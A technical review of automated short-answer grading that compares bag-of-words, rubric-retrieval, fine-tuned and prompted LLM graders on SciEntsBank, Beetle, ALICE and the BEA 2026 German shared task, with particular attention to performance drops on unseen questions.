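On questions seen in training, the bag-of-words grader beats CoMiC, which compares answers without learning any words, by seven or eight points. On SciEntsBank's new questions, the bag-of-words grader does slightly worse than a program that marks every answer as incorrect, while CoMiC's score drops by less than two points.

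The ETS runs provide a similar comparison within one system. Run 3 adds to run 1's features those that depend on marked answers, namely the student's words and the similarity to correct answers from other students. These additions raised the five-label score by 0.148 on Beetle's UA set and 0.105 on SciEntsBank's. On SciEntsBank, they lowered it by 0.076 on new questions and 0.033 on new subjects. On Beetle's new questions, they raised it by 0.039, probably because all of Beetle's questions are about circuits and many have similar answers.

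The evidence is strong that learned vocabulary inflates results on old questions, but mixed on whether it makes a grader worse on new ones. Zesch and colleagues expected word features to mislead a grader on new questions. When they removed those features, the UQ score on SciEntsBank rose from 0.376 to 0.397 with five labels but fell from 0.678 to 0.644 with two. The UA score fell in both cases.

Graders that never learn question-specific words can avoid the drop. In a side task at SemEval, Zesch and colleagues' program judged whether a student had expressed a particular relation from the reference answer, such as that a fruit contains seeds. Its best version scored 0.782 on UA, 0.765 on UQ and 0.816 on UD. However, the unseen subjects were also easier in this task, since simple word matching scored 0.670 on UA and 0.731 on UD.

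### Learned label frequencies

A grader can also learn how often students get each question right. Suppose 80% of the answers to one question are correct and 80% of the answers to another are incorrect. A program that recognises the question can reach 80% accuracy on both without reading any answers, but these rates don't help it grade a third question.

Several SemEval systems had an explicit way to learn how common each label is for a given question. The naive Bayes classifier starts from the question's own label frequencies. Ott and colleagues added the question's code to the bag of words so that the model could adjust to each question. Heilman and Madnani captured label frequencies with a feature that is always 1, using one general copy and separate copies for each subject and question.

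None of this shows how much of the drop is due to label frequencies, though the mechanism certainly exists in these systems. ETS had the constant feature in all three runs, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

A grader may learn a question's label frequencies even without being given a code for the question. Aldabe, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2015), in *Supervised Hierarchical Classification for Student Answer Scoring*, trained a five-label classifier on 30 similarity measures and no individual words. It scored 0.571 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.415 on the SemEval test data, where about 86% of the answers are to new questions. They describe some of the measures as comparing the question with its reference answer. These measures have the same value for every student, so the classifier could use them to identify the question. A transformer that receives the reference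 answer could also use it to identify a question seen in training. Both explanations are inferences. Training a grader with the students' answers blanked out would test them, because any accuracy above that of always choosing the most frequent label would have to come from recognising the question.

### Reliance on word overlap

When the words a grader has learned don't apply to a new question, it can still measure how much of the reference answer the student has reproduced. Padó tested how much other features add to this measure on new questions, using five datasets in English and German. One decision tree used only the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the student's answer. Another used a full set of features, including grammar, meaning and the output of an entailment program.

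On four datasets the two trees did not differ significantly. On SciEntsBank the single-feature tree was significantly better, with an F1 of 61.8 against 52.8 for the full model. The full model had reached 66.0 when Padó held out one training question at a time, so the 16 test questions may be unusual. Even so, years of work on deeper features had done little to improve grading on new questions.

Word overlap helps explain why scores on new questions are so low, because it can be applied to any question but grades poorly, as Ben's answer showed. It doesn't explain the drop by itself, since the overlap baseline scores nearly the same on old and new SciEntsBank questions. Padó's test covers only feature-based graders. Transformers may fall back on overlap too, but Camus and Filighera's scores don't show what their models relied on.

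The usefulness of each feature also varies between questions. Padó later found that the amount of variation in students' answers roughly indicates how difficult a question is, and that this can help choose the best features for an unseen question. A teacher can measure the variation once students have answered, before marking anything.

### Reference answers with only one correct wording

Marked answers to an old question give a grader many correct wordings to learn from, such as Ben's "no way round", but for a new question it has only the teacher's wording.

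This explanation is plausible but mostly untested. ETS's first run, which compares answers only with the reference answers, lost just 0.005 between UA and UQ on Beetle, where a question can have many reference answers, and 0.048 on SciEntsBank. The smaller loss on Beetle fits the explanation, but it could also arise because Beetle's questions resemble each other more. Run 3 kept run 2's word features and added similarity to the reference answers and to other students' correct answers, but the UA scores barely changed, which gives the explanation little support.

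Some of a grader's apparent errors are errors in the labels, because the people and rules that assign labels can also misjudge unfamiliar wording. One Beetle question asks why a bulb was off when a switch was open, and the reference answer is that no closed path contained both the bulb and the battery. A student wrote "switch Z created a gap in the closed circuit required for bulb C". The dataset labels this answer contradictory, but Aldabe and colleagues' program graded it correct, and they agree with the program. They checked 20 answers that were labelled contradictory but accepted by the program, and found five ambiguous.

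A direct test would be to write several more reference answers for each unseen question and grade the same student answers again. If grading improved, teachers could also add reference answers, because they can write them before anyone sits the test.

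## Graders that score against the written rubric

A teacher can write a rubric along with a new question, so a grader that uses the rubric has the marking criteria before any student answers. For the rewired bulb question, with the bulbs on separate branches, the rubric would give full marks to an answer that says the other bulb stays lit because its branch is still a complete loop. Such a grader only has to learn to judge whether an answer fits a description, and it can learn that from marked answers to any question.

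This may not solve the problem. The grader still has to recognise that Ben's "no way round" means the loop is no longer complete, which it can't learn from the rubric. It may also learn to identify the training questions by their rubrics, as a model can by their reference answers, and go back to rewarding question-specific phrases.

### Rubric retrieval, step by step

Rubric retrieval is the main method that Sun and colleagues test on ALICE, their German benchmark. For Ben's answer to the original bulb question, it works like this:

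1. The program pairs the answer with the description of each rubric level, which gives three pairs. Each pair can also include the question and the reference answer.
2. A pretrained language model processes each pair, and a final layer turns the result into one number, *z*, for how well the description fits the answer.
3. A function called softmax converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

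   *P*<sub>*j*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>)

   The sum covers only the levels of this question.
4. The program chooses the level with the highest probability.

With invented values of *z*, Ben gets the 2 that his teacher gave him:

| Rubric level | *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: states neither the outcome nor the reason | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
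| 1: states one but not both | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.30 |
| 2: states both | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

Training adjusts the program to reduce −ln *P* for the level that the human marker chose, which here is −ln 0.67 = 0.40. This quantity changes with each *z* at a rate equal to the error in that level's probability. For Ben's answer, the rate is 0.33 for level 2, which training pushes up, and 0.30 for level 1 and only 0.03 for level 0, which it pushes down. Most of the correction therefore separates levels 2 and 1, the two that the grader came closest to confusing.

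This competition between levels is useful because neighbouring descriptions often overlap. Sun and colleagues also tried treating each pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, with a target of 1 for the correct level and 0 for the others. In another variant, the model processed the answer and the rubric level separately, and the program combined the two results afterwards. These are average macro-F1 scores (out of 100) over six pretrained models, for grading the overall answer with the question and sample solution included:

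| Design | Unseen answers (UA) | Unseen questions (UQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric retrieval | 72.0 | 63.9 |
| Separate yes-or-no decisions | 72.1 | 61.5 |
| Answer and rubric processed separately | 72.2 | 62.0 |

The three designs score almost the same on old questions, so testing only on unseen answers would have given no reason to prefer the first. On new questions, the first design leads the other two by only about 2 points, but its lead grows to about 4 and 6.5 points when the models receive just the answer and the rubric.

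This approach is slower because a question with three levels needs three passes through the model for every answer. ALICE's 10,781 training answers become more than 32,000 pairs. In their paper on rubric spans, Sun and colleagues left rubric retrieval out of their tests of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters because it would have required too much computation.

### Fixed labels and answer-rubric alignment

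Sequence classification needs only one pass. On ALICE, the model receives the student's answer and the sample solution, sometimes with the question and rubric. Even when it receives the rubric, it uses the same "level 2" output for every question, and nothing in its design ties that output to the rubric's description of level 2. Some ALICE questions also lack one of the usual levels. A classifier can still choose the missing level, whereas rubric retrieval considers only the levels that exist.

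ASAP-SAS mixes questions with three and four score levels, so it can test whether one grader handles different scales. Sun and colleagues trained one rubric-retrieval model on all ten questions and got an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.791. That equals the best earlier result in their comparison, from a system with a separate model for each question. A shared model can therefore be as accurate as separate ones, but the experiment didn't test transfer, because all the test answers were to questions the model had seen in training.

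Answer-rubric alignment tries to combine the speed of a classifier with the flexibility of retrieval. Sebastian Gombert's team presented it at LAK, a conference on learning analytics, in 2026. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the program puts the answer and all the rubric levels into a single text, and the model processes that text once. From the model's output, the program takes one list of numbers for the answer, **a**, and one for each level, **r**<sub>*k*</sub>. A bilinear layer then scores each level:

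*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = **a**<sup>T</sup>**W** **r**<sub>*k*</sub>

The learned matrix **W** determines which features of an answer count as matching which features of a description. The program assigns the answer the level with the highest score.

On ALICE's unseen questions, alignment did worse than retrieval and usually worse than plain classification. The table gives macro-F1 for the overall answer.

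| Pretrained model | Sequence classification | Answer-rubric alignment | Rubric retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 60.9 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 64.6 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 68.9 | 64.2 | – |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.2 | 62.6 | – |

The weakness is probably in **a**. These models process text from left to right, and the answer comes before the rubric in this input format, so the numbers representing the answer can't reflect what the rubric requires. Gombert's original version may have less of this problem if it uses a model that processes text in both directions. RUSPAN, the team's own one-pass design, usually pairs each level with a representation of the whole input instead of **a**.

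Mistral, a larger classifier, scored 68.9 with a single pass per answer, which is within a point of the best rubric-retrieval result, so a school with enough computing power may not need retrieval to grade overall answers.

### Results on ALICE's held-out questions

Besides the 22 held-out questions, ALICE has 90 others, whose answers Sun and colleagues divided into training data and a UA set of 2,695 answers. The answers come with three kinds of score:

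- **Overall performance** is how well the answer deals with the question, on three levels from incorrect to correct.
- **Knowledge elements** are the concepts that a good answer should use. For the solar-cell question, one element is electrical energy. A student reaches the top level by using voltage to make a point about energy conversion, and a lower level by using it to explain something else.
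- **Skills** are scientific activities such as forming a hypothesis or reasoning from results. Most have just two levels, present and not present.

Mathematics questions have no scores for knowledge elements or skills, which leaves 17 unseen questions for those two tasks.

The team fine-tuned six models: two multilingual encoders (models that represent text without generating any) and four versions of Llama with 1 or 3 billion parameters. They gave each model a basic input and a fuller one. The table shows the best macro-F1 for each method and the best result from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that received no training on the task.

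| Task | Retrieval, UA | Classification, UA | Retrieval, UQ | Classification, UQ | GPT-5-mini, UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 76.7 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Knowledge elements | 72.5 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Skills | 71.8 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 59.5 |

The two fine-tuned methods score within half a point of each other on old questions, but retrieval leads by 3.1, 6.6 and 4.8 points on new ones. This would be expected if rubrics matter most when a grader has no marked answers to the question. Scores still drop on new questions with retrieval. The Llama model that produced both of the best overall scores did 7.2 points worse on new questions than on old ones.

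The table makes retrieval's lead in overall performance look more secure than it is, because each figure is the best of twelve test results. When I average all twelve, retrieval leads by only about one point on new questions. Training settings alone can make a bigger difference. The same 1-billion-parameter Llama classifier, with the same kinds of input, scored 63.8 in the ALICE paper and 60.9 in the paper on rubric spans. The evidence is better for knowledge elements and skills, where retrieval's average leads are about seven and five points.

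Sun and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the difference between tasks. A grader can often estimate overall performance by comparing the answer with the sample solution. But the sample solution for the solar-cell question doesn't define "targeted use" of electrical energy, so a grader needs the rubric for that.

Even retrieval's advantage on knowledge elements depends on the measure. On new questions, the best classifier had a QWK of 0.648 and the best retrieval model 0.646. Retrieval probably helps with these elements by recognising the less common levels, which affect macro-F1 more than QWK. It kept a small lead in QWK for overall performance (0.696 against 0.663) and skills (0.560 against 0.538).

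Adding the question and sample solution to the rubric raised the best Llama model's overall score on new questions from 62.6 to 69.5 but lowered that of XLM-RoBERTa, one of the encoders, from 62.2 to 55.8. With the rubric alone, the Llama model did worse than a classifier built on the same model and given only the sample solution, which scored 66.4. A rubric level such as "one statement about either the angle or the illuminated area" is hard to apply without knowing which statements would be right.

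### What happens without the rubric

The ALICE experiments also show what a classifier loses when it has no rubric. These are average macro-F1 scores over the six models on unseen questions:

| Method and input | Overall | Knowledge elements | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: answer, sample solution | 62.9 | 43.2 | 49.5 |
| Classification: the same plus question and rubric | 62.5 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
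| Retrieval: answer, rubric | 63.7 | 54.1 | 57.2 |
| Retrieval: the same plus question and sample solution | 63.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 |

The rubric makes almost no difference to a classifier on overall performance. On the other two tasks, adding the question and rubric improves results by six or seven points, and retrieval adds a few more.

Some of the gain on knowledge elements may come from a training problem rather than from missing criteria. Without the rubric, four of the six classifiers, including the two strongest Llama models, scored about 55 even on old questions, while the other two scored 64.5 and 70.0. A gradual loss of information seems less likely to leave four classifiers with nearly the same score.

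In their later paper, Sun and colleagues tested classifiers with and without rubric text on new questions or subjects from ALICE, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Adding the rubric helped in three of eight comparisons and hurt in the other five. They conclude that a rubric is useful when the model has to link each description to a score, and that pasting it into a classifier's input isn't enough. The knowledge and skill results above are a partial exception, because a pasted rubric did help there.

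For GPT-5-mini the rubric seems to matter far more:

| Input to GPT-5-mini, macro-F1 on UQ | Overall | Knowledge elements | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and names of the levels | 43.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Answer and rubric | 64.0 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| Answer, rubric, question and sample solution | 66.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 |

With everything in the prompt, GPT-5-mini came within 3.4 points of the best fine-tuned model on overall performance. It practically tied with that model on knowledge elements but fell 5.9 points short on skills.

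But the gain of 21 points in overall performance overstates the value of a rubric. In the first row, GPT-5-mini received neither the rubric nor the question, and a rubric reveals much of the question. The solar-cell rubric, for instance, mentions the angle of incidence and the illuminated area. A teacher deciding whether to write a rubric would want to know how well a model grades with the question and sample solution but no rubric, which Sun and colleagues didn't test. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) has a cleaner design for essays, in which the prompt contains the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version or no rubric.

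Given only the names of the levels, GPT-5-mini reached a QWK of 0.620 on knowledge elements, despite a macro-F1 of 42.6. It must have put the answers in roughly the right order while often missing the exact level, so the rubric probably helped mainly by showing where one level ends and the next begins. With the full input, its QWK was 0.704, higher than that of any fine-tuned model. On skills, its QWK was only 0.334, compared with 0.560 for the best fine-tuned model.

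### The BEA 2026 shared task

A 2026 competition tested rubric-based grading with more varied systems. It was part of BEA, an annual workshop on language technology for education. The workshop's *First Call for Papers* describes the task as scoring an answer from the question and a rubric with criteria for each level. Participants could use any method, according to *BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring for German* (2026), the announcement by DIPF, the German research institute that ran the competition with IPN.

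The competition had four tracks, one for each combination of old or new questions and two or three score levels. The team IWM-DKM won all four. The *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP* (2026) also give ranks and QWK scores for RETUYT-INCO, a lower-placed team, which help show the general level of the results.

| Track | Test set | Levels | First place | RETUYT-INCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
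| 1 | Unseen answers | 3 | IWM-DKM | 6th of 8, QWK 0.729 |
| 2 | Unseen questions | 3 | IWM-DKM | did not enter |
| 3 | Unseen answers | 2 | IWM-DKM | 4th of 9, QWK 0.674 |
| 4 | Unseen questions | 2 | IWM-DKM | 4th of 8, QWK 0.49 |

RETUYT-INCO came fourth in both two-level tracks, but its QWK was 0.18 lower on new questions. The team tried several methods and may not have used the same one in both tracks, so the drop isn't a pure measure of transfer. QWK can also fall when levels are merged. On old questions, the team's three-level score was higher than its two-level score, even though it ranked lower in the three-level track.

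Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*, list the main parts of the winning system:

- **Fine-tuning with LoRA.** The team trained Qwen models, a family of open Chinese language models, by low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each large weight matrix **W** unchanged and trains two thin matrices, **B** and **A**, so that the model uses **W** + **BA**. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 64, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
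- **Restructured rubrics.** The system turned rubrics into checklists or decision trees. A tree for the bulb question could first check whether the answer gives the right outcome, then whether it gives the right reason. Two yeses would lead to level 2, one to level 1 and none to level 0. Cleo, who blamed a flat battery, would get one yes. The levels of such a tree can't overlap.
- **Background knowledge.** The team added generated subject knowledge to the material for fine-tuning. For the bulb question, this might include the fact that current needs a complete loop.
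- **Voting.** Several versions of the grader each chose a score, and the system combined their choices.

The team's own abstract also mentions thinking traces, which are written chains of reasoning that lead to a score.

Gombert and colleagues conclude that rubric-based scoring benefits most from systems that explicitly use the meaning of the rubric. The ranking is only weak evidence for this, because the winning system combined so many parts. WSE Research, which came second on three tracks and third on the other, used a simpler method: a rubric in the prompt, similar marked answers as examples, fine-tuned Qwen models and, on some tracks, a weighted combination of several models. Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, a blog post by the company behind that entry, reports that it finished 0.006 to 0.017 behind first place. If that is right, the winner's restructured rubrics and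 generated knowledge added little to the final score, or WSE Research made up for them in other ways.

WSE Research found that combining models helped on old questions, while larger single models did better on new ones. This makes sense if the team chose the combination's weights using old questions, because models that rely on similar marked answers would get large weights and then lose their advantage on new questions. But combining models can't always be a mistake on new questions, since IWM-DKM won those tracks too with a system that included voting.

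ASLAN, another team, compared three kinds of grader. On old questions, the best ones measured an answer's similarity to marked answers, and they beat language models given the rubric in a prompt. New questions had no marked answers to compare with, so the team relied mainly on the prompted models. For a question that a school uses every year, a good collection of marked answers may be more useful than the rubric.

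Detmar Meurers, who leads the winning lab, argues in IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) that reliable grading needs specialised methods, not just general AI applications. Two other entries support part of this. The SDPA team's fine-tuned models consistently beat its prompted ones, and a fine-tuned Qwen model from WSE Research beat the best commercial model that the team prompted. However, GPT-5-mini's results on ALICE's knowledge elements suggest that the advantage of specialised training depends on the task. After the competition, Gombert and colleagues still call unseen questions "a central challenge".

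### Three versions of the ALICE data

Readers may be tempted to compare the competition's scores with the ALICE results above, but the data differ.

| Version | Answers | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task (ALICE-LP 1.0) | 7,899 | 78 | Overall |
| ALICE-LP 1.1 | about 13,000 | 117 | Overall |
| ALICE, October 2026 | 16,572 | 112 | Overall, knowledge elements, skills |

(The figures for the shared task come from Netresearch and may leave out test answers whose labels the organisers kept secret.)

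For the latest version, Sun and colleagues added student answers, removed questions that had no sample solution and chose a new set of held-out questions. They warn that their results are not directly comparable with those published for ALICE-LP 1.1. The results are not directly comparable with those from the shared task either. WSE Research's best fine-tuned model had a QWK of 0.769 on the competition's trial data, and the best classifier had 0.780 on the new UA set, but we can't tell from these scores which grader is better.

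Mixing the versions could also leak test questions into training, because a question that is unseen in the October split may have been a training question in the shared task. Anyone who tests a competition model on the new UQ set should first check which of those questions the model was trained on.

### Vague, missing and machine-written rubrics

A written rubric may not contain all the criteria a grader needs to mark a new question. In one ASAP-SAS example in Sun and colleagues' paper on rubric spans, students have to describe four major steps in protein synthesis. The model's input labels the four levels "Other", "One or two key elements", "Three key elements" and "Four key elements", but doesn't list the elements. The sample solution, written by a language model instructed to use only one sentence, covers just the first step. On ASAP-SAS, a grader can learn the missing elements from the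 many marked answers to the same question, which may be why removing the generated solutions changed macro-F1 by only 0.1 points on average. On a new question, the grader would have to rely on its own knowledge of biology for those elements.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write rubrics for four of their benchmarks that lacked them. They gave it the question, the reference answers and up to ten marked student answers per level from the training data, and asked for two or three sentences on each level. A teacher with a brand-new question would have no marked answers to include.

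Generated descriptions of score levels can misrepresent the marking. One Beetle question asks why the voltage between terminal 1 and the positive terminal is 1.5 volts. The correct answer is that a gap separates them, and a student who wrote that they were connected got the lowest score. The generated description of that level says such answers show "a basic recognition of the connection" but lack detail, which treats them as vague rather than wrong.

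For an ALICE question about guppy colours, the teachers' rubric mostly counts the scientific questions a student poses: none earns 0, one earns 1 and two or more earn 2, provided they concern variation between individuals or sexes. The generated rubric reserves the top level for a deep understanding of ideas such as genetic variation and its effect on survival. A student who poses two simple, testable questions would get full marks from the teachers but might not from a program that follows the generated rubric.

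Sun and colleagues replaced human rubrics with generated ones in eight versions of RUSPAN. On ALICE's unseen questions, seven of the eight got worse, and the average loss was 1.6 points of macro-F1. On ASAP-SAS, where the questions were not new, the average loss was only 0.2 points. The datasets also differ in language and subject, so the contrast can't be attributed to new questions alone. Still, it fits the idea that a grader depends more on the rubric when it has no marked answers.

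A generated rubric can still be better than none. On SciEntsBank's unseen questions, the 3-billion-parameter versions of RUSPAN scored 4.4 points higher on average with generated descriptions than with only label names such as "partially correct". On Beetle's unseen questions, the average gain was close to zero.

ALICE's rubrics are probably better than most. Subject experts scored a trial batch of answers, and the team used their comments to improve the rubrics' wording before the main round of marking. A teacher's first draft hasn't been through that process, so graders may do worse with one than they did on ALICE's 22 held-out questions.

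## Large language models prompted without training on the task

With zero-shot prompting, a teacher can write a question and its rubric and have scores the same day, without marking any answers. Researchers can also use such a model to check the test splits, because it has no advantage from question-specific training to lose when the questions change.

### From prompt to score

Kortemeyer (2023), in *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on SciEntsBank and Beetle. For the bulb question, his prompt would contain roughly this:

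| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Role and output | Grade short student answers and return a table of student IDs and grades |
| Labels | "Correct" for a complete paraphrase of the reference answer, "contradictory" for an explicit conflict with it, "incorrect" for anything else |
| Question | A battery and two bulbs form a single loop… |
| Reference answer | The other bulb goes out, because there is a gap… |
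| Answers | Ana's, Ben's, Cleo's and Dan's, each with an ID |

Kortemeyer had the model write its grades in a table, which an ordinary program then read. Because the model produces free text, it can write something that isn't a grade. The results included "creative", "epoch" and "correc", although only 58 of 28,372 grades were missing or invalid. Kortemeyer also put several students' answers in one prompt. This saves computing time, but a student's grade could depend on which classmates' answers are in the same prompt.

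The same prompt can produce different grades on different runs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a number *z*. The software divides these numbers by a setting called temperature, turns them into probabilities with softmax, as in rubric retrieval, and picks a token at random with those probabilities. Suppose the grade "2" has a *z* of 2.0 for Ben's answer, "1" has 1.2 and nothing else is likely. At a temperature of 1, Ben gets his 2 points in 69% of runs. At 0.1, he gets them in more than 99.9%. A low temperature makes grades more repeatable but not more accurate. If "1" had the higher *z*, Ben would lose a point almost every time at 0.1.

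Seuti and Ray Choudhury measured repeatability for their benchmark, S-GRADES, by running each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.1. On SciEntsBank and Beetle, an average of about 99% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the most common label for the answer. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, about 97% did, so roughly one answer in eleven got a different label in one of its three runs. Commercial models can also change over time. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a study of essays in which GPT-4's reliability fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days.

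Irrelevant details in the prompt may affect the grade too. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing only the description of its author from "White" to "Black", and the score for writing conventions fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. Hardy ran each version only once, in 2024, so random variation could explain the difference. Still, grading doesn't require a student's race or name, so both can be left out of the prompt.

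### Contamination

The labels UA, UQ and UD describe how each test set relates to the training data, which a zero-shot model does not use. For such a model, the three sets are just answers to different mixes of questions. Kortemeyer discarded the training data and pooled the test sets, reasoning that every item was unseen.

The exception is contamination, which occurs when a model's pretraining text includes the test data. Some overlap is harmless. A model should have general knowledge about circuits, and a web page that discusses the same question reveals little about how people graded a particular student's answer. Overlap is serious when the pretraining text includes a file of the students' answers with their labels, such as the public copy of SciEntsBank.

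Kortemeyer checked whether GPT-4's training data included the datasets by asking the model about them. Its output described Beetle as a known dataset and SciEntsBank as unknown. When he asked about a SciEntsBank question in which a boy notices the car windows fogging up, the output gave no details of it. Kortemeyer thought it unlikely that the model had been trained on that text.

Recognising a dataset's name is weak evidence that a model was trained on the data. A model may know the name only from research papers, or may reproduce parts of a file without connecting them to a name. GPT-4 did better on SciEntsBank than on Beetle, the dataset it recognised, but the two differ in difficulty, so the comparison is also weak evidence about whether earlier exposure affected its scores.

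A stricter test would give the model the first half of a student's answer and ask for the rest, because children's misspellings and odd phrasing would be hard to reproduce by chance. Researchers could run the same test on answers that students wrote after the model's training ended, to measure how often the model matches an answer by guessing. They could also reword the test answers without changing their meaning and check whether grading accuracy drops.

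S-GRADES removes the test labels from its downloads and scores predictions on its own server. This helps keep the labels out of future models' training data, but SciEntsBank's labels had already been public for years.

Contamination would probably not create a gap between UA and UQ, because publishers usually release both sets together. It would more likely raise both scores and hide a real difference in difficulty.

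### GPT-4 and the missing reference answer

Kortemeyer ran every test with and without the reference answer. Without it, GPT-4 had to grade each answer based on what it had learned in training. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the precision and recall he reported and the number of correct answers in each test set.

| Two-label task | Precision | Recall | F1 for "correct" | Accuracy |
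|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank, with reference | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 80% |
| SciEntsBank, without | 0.697 | 0.768 | 0.731 | 76% |
| Beetle, with reference | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 70% |
| Beetle, without | 0.581 | 0.739 | 0.651 | 67% |

When GPT-4 graded Beetle answers without a reference answer, its F1 rose but its accuracy fell. Kortemeyer concluded that providing the reference made GPT-4 worse, and Seuti and Ray Choudhury describe the result as a slight improvement in accuracy when the reference was missing. Of Beetle's 1,258 test answers, 520 are correct. GPT-4 marked about 453 answers as correct with the reference and about 661 without it. Without the reference, it recognised 87 more correct answers but also accepted 122 more wrong ones. F1 for "correct" doesn't count wrong answers that the model rightly rejects, so it only partly reflects this increase in wrong answers accepted.

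GPT-4 therefore became more lenient without the reference answer, but not more accurate. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since it required a complete paraphrase of the reference when there was one, but only a correct and comprehensive answer when there wasn't.

The choice of measure also affects Kortemeyer's main conclusion, that GPT-4 was about as good as older hand-built graders and worse than fine-tuned ones. He compared GPT-4's F1 for "correct" with SemEval scores that average over both labels. Averaged over both labels, GPT-4's F1 on SciEntsBank is about 0.79, not 0.74. The UQ and UD scores in his comparison range from 0.58 to 0.74, so GPT-4 did better than those systems on new questions and subjects. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was slightly better, at 0.81, but had no separate scores for the three test sets. On Beetle, GPT-4's recalculated score is about 0.70, equal to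 the best UQ scores in the comparison and well below the best UA score of 0.89.

With three labels, GPT-4 found only 20% of Beetle's contradictory answers and labelled most of the rest of them incorrect. This may be due more to how the labels were defined than to GPT-4's understanding of physics. Beetle's "contradictory" label also covers completely wrong answers, but the prompt reserved it for answers that explicitly conflict with the reference answer. A fine-tuned model can learn how a dataset uses its labels from marked answers to other questions, while a zero-shot model has only the definition in the prompt.

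### Are the new questions harder?

If a prompted model also scores lower on the UQ set, the new questions are probably harder. The 2026 BEA competition is a small test of this. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry whose two-label QWK was 0.18 lower on new questions than on old ones.

The two scores appear to come from different methods. *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 3 (Unseen Answers)* (2026), a page on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, attributes the UA score of 0.674 to meta-prompting, in which a language model first writes a grading prompt based on marked examples from the training data. Wizwand's *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 4 (Unseen Questions)* (2026) attributes the UQ score of 0.49 to a plain prompt for Gemini 3 Flash.

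The two pages also list results on both tracks for two methods, the plain prompt and a support vector machine (SVM). The team trained the SVM, an older type of classifier, on short sequences of text from the answers.

| Grader | QWK, UA | QWK, UQ | Drop | Weighted F1, UA | Weighted F1, UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.108 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| Trained SVM | 0.520 | 0.341 | 0.179 | 80.6 | 73.6 |

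The SVM's drop was 0.179 and the prompt's was 0.108. Subtracting the second from the first, as with the key-word rule in the 2008 experiment, gives an estimate of 0.071 for the drop due to poor transfer. On this estimate, about 60% of the SVM's drop would have occurred even with perfect transfer. Contamination is unlikely to explain Gemini's scores, since the organisers introduced the dataset for this competition.

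The estimate could easily be wrong. Only one of the prompt's two scores, the 0.49, matches a figure in the team's abstract. The 0.598 comes from Wizwand's listing. Questions that are hard for Gemini may not be equally hard for an SVM. QWK also depends on the mix of labels, although the fall in weighted F1 suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

Other researchers came close to running the same check. Sun and colleagues prompted five models on ALICE's unseen questions but not on its unseen answers, while Aggarwal and colleagues prompted models on EngSAF's unseen answers but not on its unseen questions. Kortemeyer used GPT-4 to grade all three SciEntsBank sets but reported only pooled scores. He published his data, so another researcher could probably calculate a score for each set without running the model again.

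A more thorough check would use several prompted models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, apply item response theory, a method that test designers developed to separate students' ability from the difficulty of questions. Here the language models take the place of the students, and each answer they grade is a test item. In the simplest version of the theory, a grader with ability θ grades an answer of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

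*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

A grader with an ability of 1 would be right 73% of the time on answers of difficulty 0 and 62% of the time on answers of difficulty 0.5. If researchers estimated each answer's difficulty, *b*, from the results of many models not trained on the task, they could compare the average difficulty of the unseen-answers (UA) and unseen-questions (UQ) sets before testing a fine-tuned grader on either.

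### Marked examples from the right dataset and the wrong one

S-GRADES covers 14 datasets, about half of them essays. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with three kinds of prompt and the three possible pairs of them:

- **Deductive:** the prompt gives general scoring rules, such as partial credit for a correct number without an explanation.
- **Inductive:** the prompt includes five marked examples from the dataset's training data.
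- **Abductive:** the model considers possible explanations of what the student understands and scores the most plausible one.

The published S-GRADES templates contain the question, the student's response and the range of scores, but no rubric or reference answer, so the marked examples are the main source of information about how strict a dataset's markers were. S-GRADES is therefore a useful test of how much examples help, but a poor guide to how well a model would grade with a teacher's rubric. On the short-answer datasets with numerical scores, the models' average QWK was only 0.34 to 0.43.

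Combining examples with general rules worked best overall on those datasets, but the effect of examples varied widely. On chemistry answers, Gemini's QWK was 0.51 with rules and 0.70 with examples. On engineering answers, it was 0.26 with rules and −0.20 (worse than chance) with examples, though that test set has only 198 answers.

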